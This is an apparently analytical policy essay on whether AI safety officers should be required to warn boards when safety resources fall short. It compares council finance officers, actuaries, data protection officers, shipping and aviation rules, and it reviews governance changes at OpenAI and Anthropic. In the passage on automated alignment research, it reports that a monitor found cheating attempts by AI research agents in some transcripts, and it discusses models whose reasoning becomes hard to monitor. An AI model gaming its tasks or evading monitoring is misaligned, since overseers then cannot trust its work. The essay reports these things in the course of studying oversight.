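A missed deadline is much harder to dispute, but it comes late, and a company can avoid it by moving the date. On May 5, 2026, ten days before the first phase of its ambitious security research projects was due, Anthropic postponed the deadline to September 30. It had decided to use the resources on its broader security goal for the time being, and expected that to do more for safety. That may well have been the right decision, but it also means the company lacked the resources to pursue both goals on the original schedule. A board would want to know that, even though no deadline had passed. A deadline postponed for lack of resources should therefore count as missed.

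One possible sign is a refused request for resources, which leaves a dated record. OpenAI's Superalignment team would have shown this sign many times. But teams usually ask for more than they get, so most refusals mean little. Staff who expect to be refused may also stop asking, and then the record shows fewer refusals even as the shortage gets worse. A refusal is a reason to recheck whether the plan can still meet every commitment without the requested resources, and to warn only if it can't.

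A new model that the plan doesn't cover is probably the most useful trigger of the four, because an officer can notice it without judging anyone's motives and before the team has skipped a test. Anthropic's policy offers a precedent. It gives the company 30 days to publish a risk analysis after determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than those it has already analysed. A similar deadline could apply to the budget, and the count should start when the company adds the model to the release calendar. The deadline needn't cover minor variants that the framework doesn't require anyone to test.

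Warning of a shortfall makes sense when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, where *p* is the chance that the shortfall is real, *L* is the harm from a late warning and *F* is the harm from a false alarm. If a late warning does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the officer should speak up whenever the chance exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. The factor of ten is a guess, but a late warning does seem worse. A false alarm takes up part of a board meeting and perhaps delays a release unnecessarily. After a late warning, the company can only delay the release or test less, because new staff couldn't start in time.

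False alarms do more harm as they accumulate, because directors stop reading them. A 9% rule would have the officer warning every quarter about many plans that look fully covered. The 100% line is less cautious, but everyone can check it. The officer would recalculate whenever the company adds a model, moves a safety deadline or refuses a request, and warn if any resource falls below the line.

### Research that nobody can cost

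The main objection to this approach is that it suits testing but not research. A team can estimate what another round of evaluations will take because it has already done several, but nobody knows how many person-weeks it would take to learn how to control an AI system much smarter than people, or whether more staff time would help.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the objection a firmer basis. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. They argue that alignment research is full of fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, including deciding how to divide resources between lines of research. If they are right, an officer's numerical estimate of what alignment research needs would be little more reliable than an opinion.

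The objection is correct about results, and an officer shouldn't claim to know what resources a discovery will take. But an auditor can check whether a company supplied the budget it promised. If OpenAI had defined its 20% properly, anyone with the usage logs could have checked each quarter how many GPU-hours the work received, without judging the quality of the research. So a research commitment should count as complete when the company has supplied the promised people and chips on schedule. Managers can meet such a target by relabelling other work as safety research, so the auditor also has to check what the chips were running. Even a fully honoured pledge may be far too small to solve the problem.

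AI agents now do some of this research, which makes the staffing estimates even less certain. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and closed 23% of the performance gap between the models. The agents closed 97% in five more days, over 800 hours of combined work, at about $22 an hour. But their best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on its production training system.

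In August 2026 Anthropic reported better results from a later trial, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours fixing alignment failures in an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic was testing its own models on problems that benchmarks can score, and it concedes that some failures have no benchmark. Its automated tests of its biological weapons filters show a similar saving in calendar time, since they did in 24 to 48 hours what takes outside bug hunters weeks to months.

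It's less clear how much human time this frees. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper behind the August result, reports that starting the agents from human-written ideas didn't help them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people were still pivotal in creating benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. The tasks may explain the difference, since Anthropic's agents had a score to raise, while anyone designing a benchmark must first decide what is worth measuring.

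Somebody also has to check the agents' work. A monitoring model found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts from the August study. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to spot than people's, because training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.

In the invented quarter, agents might take over half of the 270 person-weeks of evaluation work. If checking the results takes people a quarter of the time saved, the department needs about 399 person-weeks in total, and the 408 it has are enough. If checking takes half the time saved, the department needs about 433 and has 94% of that. In both cases the agents need GPU time to run, and the plan was already 2.5 million GPU-hours short.

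## Which other professions must warn that resources fall short?

Once a safety officer has calculated a shortfall, somebody with power over the budget has to hear about it. Lawmakers in other fields have already written rules for that moment. The closest match is the chief finance officer of an English council. Insurance, data protection, shipping and aviation have their own versions, each missing at least one part of the duty. (Bank risk officers are another obvious comparison, but research on them mostly concerns their rank.)

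### The finance officer of an English council

English councils run services such as social care, housing and waste collection, and by law they must set a balanced budget every year. Each council puts one officer in charge of its finances. The *Local Government Finance Act 1988* normally requires this officer to belong to a listed accountancy body. Section 114 requires the officer to report if the council's spending in a financial year appears likely to exceed the resources available to meet it. This includes proposed spending, so the officer can report a gap before the council spends the money.

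The report goes to the council's external auditor and to every councillor. The officer has to make it personally, and a nominated member of staff can step in only if the officer is absent or ill. The council must also give the officer whatever staff, accommodation and other resources are "in his opinion sufficient" for these duties. A council leader who thinks two accountants are plenty therefore has no say if the officer thinks the job needs four. (This covers the work of reporting, not the council's services, which may still be desperately short of money.)

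What happens next is in section 115, which Parliament has amended since the 2008 text followed here:

1. On the day the officer sends out the report, a freeze begins. The council may not enter any new agreement that could involve spending money.
2. The officer can allow exceptions, but only in writing, with reasons, and only if the agreement would stop the situation getting worse, improve it or prevent it from happening again.
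3. The council must meet within 21 days to decide whether it agrees with the report and what to do about it. It can't delegate this to a committee.
4. The freeze lasts until the end of the first working day after the council has finished considering the report.

If the council signs a forbidden agreement, the law treats the council as having had no power to sign it. The freeze continues until councillors hold the meeting, so they gain nothing by delaying it.

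The freeze doesn't affect spending under existing agreements, as Turner points out in *No such thing as a s114 notice*, so it is narrower than newspaper talk of bankruptcy suggests. (Turner is the senior legal officer at Essex County Council, and his title refers to the fact that the Act calls these documents reports, not notices.) The statutory controls end after the first working day following the meeting, whatever the councillors decide there. Even if they reject the whole report, they can then sign new contracts, although they must still balance the budget. Turner advises councils to adopt their own spending controls at the meeting. He says this doesn't always happen, which can cause confusion about whether section 114 still applies.

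So the law requires councillors to consider the problem, but not to solve it. A similar rule at OpenAI in 2023 would have put the Superalignment team's refused requests for chips before every director. The company couldn't have signed new deals until the board had discussed those requests, though the board could still have refused them.

Harbord, who sat on the working party that made recommendations for section 114, writes in *The responsibilities of the section 151 officer* that by 1988 a growing number of finance officers no longer belonged to their council's top management team. A section 114 report was a way to get their views to the full council before it took a decision. The working party expected reports about particular projects and never thought officers would use the power widely. OpenAI's interim head of safety systems, who reports to a vice president, is in a similar position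 to the finance officers outside top management.

Finance officers also have a more routine duty. When the council sets its budget each year, the officer must report on how robust the estimates are and whether the reserves are adequate, and the council must take that report into account. The report is very close to an adequacy statement. Harbord considers it the officer's most important day-to-day document and finds it increasingly hard to write, because it could easily cause trouble for its author later in the year.

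### What the notices achieved

For thirty years, finance officers rarely used section 114. The Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee's *The Funding and Sustainability of Local Government Finance* (2025) counts four notices for financial distress between 1988 and 2018, and eleven more from seven councils by July 2025. The Institute for Government's *Local government section 114 (bankruptcy) notices* gives slightly different totals, partly because it includes notices about unlawful spending.

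The financial year starts in April, so the dates show how far into the year each of the seven councils first issued a notice about a shortfall. The last column comes from the government's list, *Exceptional Financial Support for local authorities for 2026-27*.

| Council | First shortfall notice | Full months of the year gone | Support agreed in principle for 2026-27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northamptonshire | February 2018 | 10 | Council abolished in 2021 |
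| Croydon | November 2020 | 7 | £119.0m |
| Slough | July 2021 | 3 | £42.9m |
| Thurrock | December 2022 | 8 | £68.9m |
| Woking | June 2023 | 2 | £58.1m |
| Birmingham | September 2023 | 5 | None listed |
| Nottingham | November 2023 | 7 | None listed |

When a notice comes late, less of the year's spending is left to cut. A council heading for a 5% overspend on its annual budget with five months left has to cut about 12% from the rest of the year's spending. With two months left, as in Northamptonshire, it would have to cut 30%.

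The timing of a notice alone doesn't show that an officer was slow, because some shortfalls open suddenly and others date back years. There is better evidence of delay in two cases. Max Caller, whom the government sent to inspect Northamptonshire, reported in March 2018 that the council had lost tight control of its budget in 2013-14, about four years before the notice. In Croydon, the external auditor, Grant Thornton, published a report in the public interest on October 23, 2020, before the finance officer issued a notice on November 11. Croydon issued two more notices, the last in 2022.

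A council can also avoid a notice altogether. Under exceptional financial support, the government lets a council borrow, or use money from selling assets, to pay for day-to-day services. Section 114 counts borrowed sums as resources, so permission to borrow removes the legal reason for a notice, although the council's costs haven't changed and it now has interest to pay. Community Care's *Almost one in five councils granted ‘exceptional’ financial support* describes preventing notices as the scheme's general purpose.

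The scheme has grown quickly. According to the National Audit Office's *Local government financial sustainability* (2025), 42 authorities had received support since 2020-21. For 2026-27 the government agreed to support 35 councils with around £1.5 billion, up from 29 councils the year before (Local Government Lawyer, *Government confirms 35 councils to receive £1.5bn in exceptional financial support*). Meanwhile, the committee's count of notices to July 2025 appears to include none after Nottingham's in November 2023.

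The Institute for Government thinks some of the supported councils would probably have issued notices without that support, though it concedes that this is difficult to prove. Its best example is Somerset, whose finance officer reported that the 2024/25 budget could not balance without the support. Somerset got permission worth up to £76.9 million, and its officer did not issue a notice. In July 2026, however, the government issued the council a formal notice to fix its "fragile financial position" (*New blow to Somerset Council's finances as government issues formal notice*, 2026).

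In a similar case, Brighton and Hove's auditors warned that without "urgent clarity and decisive action" the 2026-27 budget could trigger a notice (Booker-Lewis, 2026, *Auditor prompts key budget risk questions from councillors*). John Hooton, the interim finance director, told councillors he would issue one only if the council could neither set a balanced budget nor manage its finances during the year. In February the government agreed in principle to £15 million of support. In October, *York council may seek government help over £32m budget gap* (Eichler, 2026) reported that York might ask for the same kind of help.

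In February 2026 the government agreed in principle to give Lambeth £50 million in support for 2024-25, a financial year that had ended ten months earlier. Revised accounts might explain the delay, but it is hard to see how a warning system based on each year's spending was working well there.

Accounting rules can hide a shortfall too. One rule lets councils keep their deficits on special educational needs off their balance sheets. In February 2025 the National Audit Office said 43% of councils might have to issue notices if the rule expired without a replacement, according to Eichler (2025). The government later extended the rule.

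An officer has good reasons to look hard for alternatives to a notice. *Local government finance*, by the law firm DWF, says that many commercial contracts now treat a notice as a default, which lets the other side end the contract or demand the council's shares in a joint venture. The government may also send in commissioners to run parts of the council at the council's expense, for about £1,000 a day.

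A section 114 notice may be most useful as a threat. In February 2026 Hampshire's finance officer, Andrew Lowe, set out two budgets in a report to the council's cabinet. One needed a 14.99% rise in council tax, which residents would have to approve in a referendum. The other, with a 4.99% rise, would take £101.9 million from reserves and leave too little to balance the following year's budget. Without more government help, Lowe wrote, he would then have "no choice" but to issue a notice before the council agreed that budget, according to the Haslemere Herald's *Hampshire County Council faces bankruptcy warning over £136m deficit*. The council's leader said he wasn't convinced that this was the time for the larger rise. Still, Lowe had told the cabinet about the gap a year ahead, and what it would take to close it. I wouldn't expect the same report to have as much influence without section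 114.

Whether notices repair a council's finances is much less clear. Four of the seven councils in the table still need support three to six years after their first notice. This could mean that notices don't work, or that only councils in the worst trouble issue them. Pete Marland of the Local Government Association told the committee that section 114 suited the first cases, which were failures of governance, but doesn't make councils financially sustainable. The Institute for Government finds some mismanagement behind every notice, alongside years of cuts and rising demand. If a shortfall has external causes, warning the people in an organisation can only help them choose what to give up.

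### An actuary who can go to the regulator

If councillors ignore the report, the council finance officer can only issue another one. Canada's Insurance Companies Act provides a second step.

The directors of each federally regulated insurer must appoint an actuary. Every year, the actuary uses the profession's accepted methods to work out how much money the company needs to pay future claims. The actuary also meets the directors or their audit committee at least once a year to report on the company's financial position.

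Section 369 applies when the actuary finds something that has a material adverse effect on the company's finances and needs fixing. Suppose people with disability policies are staying off work longer than expected, and the insurer's reserves are $40 million too low. The actuary must report this in writing to the chief executive and chief financial officer, and give the directors a copy. If the company doesn't take suitable action, the actuary must immediately send the report to the federal regulator (the Superintendent of Financial Institutions) and tell the directors.

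Management has a chance to fix the problem privately, and everyone knows what will happen if it doesn't. The actuary decides whether management's response is suitable. The Act doesn't say how long the actuary should wait before deciding, which is a weakness because a chief executive can repeatedly promise action next quarter.

The directors can remove an actuary, but the company must notify the Superintendent. The departing actuary must also write to the directors and the Superintendent with the reasons for leaving, or what the actuary believes them to be, and anyone offered the job must ask for that statement before accepting. These requirements place almost no burden on an insurer unless it has something to hide.

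Outsiders can't easily judge how well section 369 works, because when it works best, management fixes the reserves after the first letter and nobody else hears of it. The reports that reach the Superintendent are also confidential. The council record is public, though far messier.

### Officers with a right to resources

Data protection officers are better protected than actuaries but have a much weaker duty to warn. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations that handle personal data to appoint an officer who advises them and checks that they follow data protection rules. Under Article 38, the organisation must give the officer the resources needed for these tasks, access to the data, and the chance to keep up their expertise. It may not instruct the officer on how to perform the tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer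 reports directly to top management.

But Article 38 doesn't require the officer to report a shortage. It requires the employer to provide the resources, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The regulator can't impose that fine if it never learns of the shortage. The officer is the regulator's point of contact under the regulation and may report the shortage, but can also decide that this would be unwise.

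The right to resources is also limited to the officer's own tasks. A hospital could give its data protection officer three assistants and a generous training budget while having too few engineers to encrypt patient records. An AI company that copied Article 38 might fund its safety officer well and still underfund its testing team.

Protection from dismissal has limits as well. In 2018 the German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer and said it was outsourcing the work in a restructuring. Article 38 of the GDPR forbids dismissing officers for doing their job, so an employer may be able to dismiss one by giving another reason, whether real or a plausible pretext. German law is stricter and allows dismissal only for a serious cause. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that a country may set a stricter rule, provided it doesn't undermine the GDPR's aims.

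In merchant shipping, the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, mandatory for many ships since 1998, requires each company to designate someone on land with direct access to its highest level of management. This designated person ashore monitors the safety of each ship's operation and is responsible for "ensuring that adequate resources and shore-based support are applied, as required".

The Code grew partly out of the loss of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Captains at the company had earlier asked for indicator lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, but managers had dismissed the idea, even though the lights were cheap. The captains had no one on land with the duty and the access to take their request to the company's top management.

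The designated person is meant to fill that gap, but the Code doesn't specify what counts as adequate, how quickly to report a shortage or how management must respond. It also doesn't protect the designated person from dismissal. The designated person is responsible for resources that somebody else controls. If the company refuses to pay for a repair, the designated person has failed to ensure adequate resources, and so has a reason not to record the refusal.

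Outside inspection partly makes up for this. A shipping company needs a certificate to operate its ships, and auditors acting for the flag state (the country where it registers them) check its safety system every year. They can find a shortage that the designated person never reported, and the flag state can withdraw the certificate over a serious failure.

### An executive who controls the money

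US aviation rules deal with the mismatch between safety commitments and resources by making the person who controls the resources responsible for safety. Airlines must have a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards and reducing risks. In 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration extended the requirement to charter operators, some air tour operators and certain manufacturers.

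Under 14 CFR 5.25, each of them must identify an accountable executive. This person must have final authority over the operations, control the money and staff they require, and keep ultimate responsibility for their safety performance. The executive signs the safety policy, which must include a clear statement about providing the necessary resources. The executive must also review safety performance regularly and order action when it is substandard.

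An airline's safety manager usually couldn't be its accountable executive, because safety managers don't control the budget. The accountable executive appoints managers to run the safety system, and those managers must regularly report to the executive on how it is performing and on any need for improvement. The managers therefore give the warning, but the rule names the executive as the person who must act on it.

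At a frontier developer, the accountable executive would almost certainly be the chief executive. When Bob McGrew relayed OpenAI's refusals to provide extra chips, the head of a safety team could reasonably have wondered who had the final say. An accountable executive would have had to take responsibility for those refusals.

The drawback is that the managers' report goes to the person who set the budget. The rule doesn't require the report to go to independent directors if the executive ignores it, and it doesn't protect the managers from dismissal. An airline executive has a strong reason to listen because the FAA supervises airlines and can act against their certificates. A chief executive without a regulator could sign the policy, accept responsibility for everything and keep underfunding the tests.

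### The five compared

| Officer | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Consequence | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council finance officer | A year's spending is likely to exceed resources | Every councillor and the external auditor | None for the officer; the council must meet within 21 days | Freeze on new agreements until the council has considered the report | Full council must vote, after advice from a panel with independent members |
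| Appointed actuary (Canada) | A matter with a material adverse effect on finances that needs fixing | Chief executive and chief financial officer, with a copy to directors; then the regulator | Immediate report to the regulator once the actuary judges action unsuitable | Regulator can intervene | Directors may remove, but actuary states the reasons to them and the regulator |
| Data protection officer (EU) | None for a shortage | Highest level of management | None | Regulator can fine an employer that withholds resources | No dismissal or penalty for performing the tasks |
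| Designated person ashore | Resources or support are inadequate, though the Code sets no test | Highest level of management | None | None directly; auditors may find the problem | None in the Code |
| Accountable executive (US aviation) | Substandard safety performance | The executive, from safety managers | "Regularly" | Executive must direct action; FAA can act against the certificate | None in the rule |

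None of the five professions sets a fixed number of days for giving a warning. The only fixed deadline is the 21 days that councils have to respond to one. A safety officer's duty would go further than these precedents if it set a deadline for both sides. The council notices suggest that it should, because councils responded within three weeks of a notice, but some of the problems had been building for years before it was issued.

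### How far the comparison holds

Councils and insurers start from figures that other people accept. The law sets the period a council must look at and roughly what counts as spending and resources, and an auditor checks the accounts. A second actuary can check whether an insurer's reserves are about right by applying the same professional standards to the first actuary's data. But nobody has settled how many person-weeks it takes to test a frontier model properly, so a chief executive who doesn't like the safety officer's estimate can say that the tests need half as many.

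This is a serious difference, but an agreed definition has helped councils less than one might expect. The government changed what counted as available money, and a special rule hid some deficits. The sums can also change a great deal. In February 2026 the government cut the support it had agreed in principle for Birmingham, covering 2020-21 to 2025-26, from about £1.43 billion to just under £1.0 billion. The cut shows how uncertain a shortfall can be even when everything is counted in pounds, though it doesn't prove the notice was a false alarm, since the council could have been short of money either way.

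Section 114 also relies on the officer's judgment. The report is meant to start a meeting, so an honest estimate with a range should be enough. Fining a company for underfunding its safety work would need a much firmer standard. The lack of agreed methods therefore weakens the case for penalties more than the case for a duty to warn.

An actuary's report that reserves are adequate is worth something because another actuary can check it. A safety officer's report that resources are adequate is less reassuring, since a reader can't check it without knowing how many runs and person-weeks the officer assumed. The report should include those assumptions so that another evaluator could at least redo the arithmetic.

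The lack of a regulator is a bigger problem for some of these models than for others. The actuary's second step depends on having a Superintendent. The ISM Code and the aviation rule are both fairly vague about resources, which is workable because inspectors visit and ships and airlines need certificates. Without inspections and certificates, appointing a designated safety person and an accountable executive would add little more than titles at an AI company. The council's procedure needs no regulator to receive the first report. The nearest equivalent at an AI company would be a report to every director, which would at least reach those who don't work for the chief executive. But directors aren't elected councillors, and the public might never hear of the report.

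*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear energy, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity. It describes a dispute over how closely AI rules should follow those of older industries, and aligns its case studies with writers who would match each rule to the kind of harm it handles best. I think that approach is right for resource warnings too, since none of the five officers has everything a safety officer would need. The paper's discussion of nuclear power warns against copying only the forms. Earlier researchers found that in Japan, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, formal compliance coexisted with the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A safety officer whose quarterly letter always reports adequate resources could likewise be complying formally while overlooking shortfalls.

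AI companies can adopt several of these features without an agreed method or a regulator. A company can make one named person personally responsible for the warning. It can let that person decide how many staff the estimate needs, as section 114 does, which would cost perhaps two or three salaries. It can send the warning to people who didn't set the budget and require them to meet within 21 days. The accountable executive is also worth copying, provided this person answers the warning and somebody else also receives it.

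The freeze needs adapting for frontier developers, because a ban on all new agreements would stop a company from hiring the evaluators it lacks unless the officer remembered to exempt them. A better rule would stop the company from adding models to the release calendar until the board has met. The officer could grant written exceptions, much as in councils.

Developers can also borrow, in effect, by releasing a model now and finishing the tests afterwards. Counting those later weeks as available hides the shortfall, just as permission to borrow does for a council. The officer should therefore count only the time before the deadline in the safety commitment.

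The Canadian rule on departures may be the easiest to adopt. Jan Leike explained his resignation from OpenAI in posts on X. Under a similar rule, he would have had to send his reasons to the company's directors, and his successor would have had to ask for those reasons before taking the job.

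## What rank, reporting line and protection would the officer need?

A safety officer's reporting line is the person or body that directs, appraises and can dismiss them. It determines whether an officer who correctly calculates a shortfall has to report it to the person who caused it. At a frontier developer, the realistic choices are the head of research, the chief executive and a safety committee of the board. OpenAI changed from one of these to another in 2026.

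### How OpenAI moved safety under research

Sam Altman apparently oversaw OpenAI's safety teams himself until about April 2026, when he told staff that he would concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centres. He handed safety to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the president. This account comes from *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a summary of a report in The Information by the little-known site Intelligibberish, so it calls for some caution, but later events fit it.

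In a memo to staff in July, Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, as vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain replaced Johannes Heidecke as head of safety systems on an interim basis. Glaese reports to Chen, according to the commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. The head of safety was therefore separated from the chief executive by two managers, Glaese and Chen, whereas in March there had apparently been none. Stan noted that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead.

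In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, and had split the work among senior staff in existing teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the story and then added a denial from a spokesperson, who said that OpenAI had not disbanded the team and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to "Saachi Jain, our head of safety". The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. In both accounts, subject specialists are now responsible for the work.

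The spokesperson left out the word "interim", possibly as shorthand, since OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a permanent appointment. Still, if all the specialists report to Jain, she is the obvious person to have the duty to warn the board. She would have to add up their shortages herself, because a cyber lead who is three person-weeks short and a biology lead who is four short may each think the gap too small to mention.

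Jain also lost experienced colleagues. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the departures that summer included Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Agarwal had also chaired the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee in which OpenAI had earlier consolidated its safety governance, according to Obsolete's *top openai catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. One of Axios' sources called the wider departures, which included the chief revenue officer, a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders, but it isn't clear whether the source meant the safety staff too.

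### What integration gains

Engadget reported that Chen presented the merger as a way to integrate safety with model development, and there are good arguments for that.

Some safety problems arise long before anyone tests a finished model. Developers monitor their models partly by reading their step-by-step reasoning, and whether this works depends on how researchers design and train the model. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, warns that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Korbak had investigated why this had happened in OpenAI's Astra-class models. If a reviewer first sees a model two weeks before release and finds that its reasoning has become unreadable, it's too late to choose a different design, but a safety researcher who attends the design meetings can object in time.

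A team inside research also hears about new models early, whereas a separate safety department might learn of a newly scheduled release weeks after the researchers do.

Integration can also shorten arguments about resources. OpenAI's Superalignment team had to ask for extra chips, and the research leadership refused. A manager who runs both research and safety can move engineers from one to the other in an afternoon. She also can't blame another department if the tests fall behind. US aviation has an accountable executive for the same reason. The people who trained a model are often the best at drawing out its full ability, so a safety team that works beside them should run better tests.

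### What it costs

Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, and she reports to the chief research officer. When both need the same engineers, she has to put one of her own responsibilities ahead of the other. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes a similar conflict in testing. Developers often evaluate their own models, and because they have strong incentives to release quickly, they may play down worrying results without realising it.

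A merged budget can also hide a shortage. Suppose the hypothetical forty-person safety department from earlier sits inside a research division of 600, and the division's head moves ten of the forty from testing to training. The division still has 600 people and the same budget, and nobody has refused a request. But the safety teams now have 306 person-weeks for the quarter instead of 408. They need 500, so their coverage has dropped from 82% to 61%. If safety had its own budget, the same move would require a transfer between departments, which leaves a record.

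The length of the chain matters too. At OpenAI, a warning from Jain that followed the management line would pass through Glaese, Chen and Altman before it reached a director. If each of them had an 80% chance of passing it on at full strength, the directors would hear it at full strength only about half the time. (The 80% is invented, and real managers influence each other, but the loss grows with every layer.)

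A company can get most of the benefits of both integration and independence, because the arguments for integration are mostly about daily work, while the objections are about who receives warnings and who controls the officer's job. Safety staff can sit with the researchers, and their head can attend research meetings, while a board committee receives the warnings and appoints or dismisses the officer. Researchers may speak less freely in front of a colleague who reports to directors, but this is probably tolerable for resource warnings, because the officer would be reporting missing person-weeks and GPU-hours, not colleagues' mistakes.

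### Reporting to the chief executive

A chief executive can settle a dispute between research and safety over the same chips and can postpone the launch. No research head can do both without permission. But the chief executive usually approved the budget and the launch date, so an officer who gives a warning is criticising the chief executive's decision. The officer also depends on the chief executive's attention. Altman gave up direct oversight of safety when he wanted more time for data centres, and nothing suggests he needed anyone's approval.

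Paul Moore, head of group regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in 2009 that the chief executive, Sir James Crosby, had dismissed him in 2004 for warning that the bank was growing too fast. Moore said his successor came from sales and had never managed risk. Crosby denied dismissing him for his warnings. HBOS asked KPMG, its own auditor, to investigate, and KPMG found against Moore. HBOS needed a rescue in 2008, four years after Moore left.

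Moore may not have been able to save the bank, because much of his work concerned the sales culture in its branches and its largest losses came from corporate lending. His case is better evidence of how weak a risk officer's position can be. The chief executive could remove him, someone from the business side could replace him, and the company chose who would investigate his complaint. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the weakness of the group's risk function was a matter of design and held Crosby responsible.

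### OpenAI's board committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could already hear a warning independently of management. Altman sat on it at first but left in September 2024, when the company made it an independent oversight committee that could delay releases. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli* describes it as the last filter before release, with the power to approve or refuse a new model.

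Paul Christiano joined the committee and the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. An officer could expect him to take a warning seriously and to know whether 90 person-weeks is a sensible estimate for an evaluation.

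Christiano would have less power over the budget than over releases. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, but the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, develops the models and presumably sets the budgets. He attends that company's board as a non-voting observer, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He could therefore vote to hold back a model because the tests were inadequate, but he couldn't vote to hire more testers. The nonprofit has some influence over money because it appoints the commercial company's directors, but replacing them to get more chips for a test would be slow.

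The committee can still use its power over releases to affect a budget if it acts early. If it announces in March that it won't approve August's model without a full round of tests, management has a reason to hire testers in April. But the committee can only do this if somebody tells it in March that the tests lack staff.

The three fired researchers addressed their letter to this committee, among others. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. This is the researchers' own account and doesn't include OpenAI's reasons for firing them. Korbak and colleagues mention rumours about a board-level memo and say that nobody at OpenAI raised it with them.

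If the letter is accurate, informal contact with directors protects nobody, because management can later treat it as misconduct. The letter also suggests that protecting only the safety officer would not be enough. Jain can't calculate a shortfall unless her staff give her honest figures, and the letter says the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak.

### Anthropic's officer and trust

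The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy already required its Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources", and the 2026 rewrite kept that duty. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for its description of the post and gave no other company more than 25%.

Few safety officers could have higher rank than Jared Kaplan, who can presumably raise a shortage with his fellow founders whenever he likes. But as chief science officer he also helps lead the research that competes with safety for staff and chips, so warning of a shortage might mean admitting that he had helped divide the resources badly. His duty to oversee resources adds to the problem by giving him the same reason to keep quiet as the designated person at a shipping company.

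Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a less direct role. Its trustees hold no shares in the company and can elect and remove some of its directors, as Schuett notes. Anthropic designed the Trust to eventually choose a majority of the board, which should make it more likely that a warning reaches directors who care about more than profit. If the board ignored a warning, the trustees could replace some of its members, but only if they knew about the warning. Sending the Trust a copy of each one would solve that problem and take little effort.

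### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of these three developers had documented a comparable post when Stelling and colleagues scored their frameworks. Across all twelve developers, the gap between typical and best promises was largest in governance, where the median score was 20% and a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 75%. Governance is also probably the easiest part to copy, since a company can create a post or a committee without solving any research problem.

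Ownership makes board protection weaker at some companies. Google DeepMind is part of Google, so the independent directors sit on the board of the parent company, Alphabet, several levels above DeepMind's safety staff. A rule that only the board may dismiss the safety officer gives less protection when the chief executive can replace the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls most of the shareholder votes. Elon Musk controls xAI.

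### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as two pages long, including a page of signatures. The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits.

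| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop models from accessing systems in unintended ways | How many people and how much compute the monitoring gets |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Who sets the team's budget and who can dismiss its head |
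| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | How much time and access the auditor gets |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that problems get fixed | Whether the committee can change a budget |

The fourth layer matters most for a duty to warn because, at six companies, it gives the officer someone outside management to warn. The committee hears directly from the internal team. If that team reports that monitoring doesn't work because four of its ten engineers have left, the committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it.

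But the team's job is to check controls, and many shortages never break a control. A team can run every existing monitor properly even when next quarter's tests lack staff. Long-term research seems to fall outside the accord, so the accord wouldn't have helped the Superalignment team get its chips. Neither Mascellino nor Business Standard reports any provision on safety budgets or on dismissing the people who run the checks.

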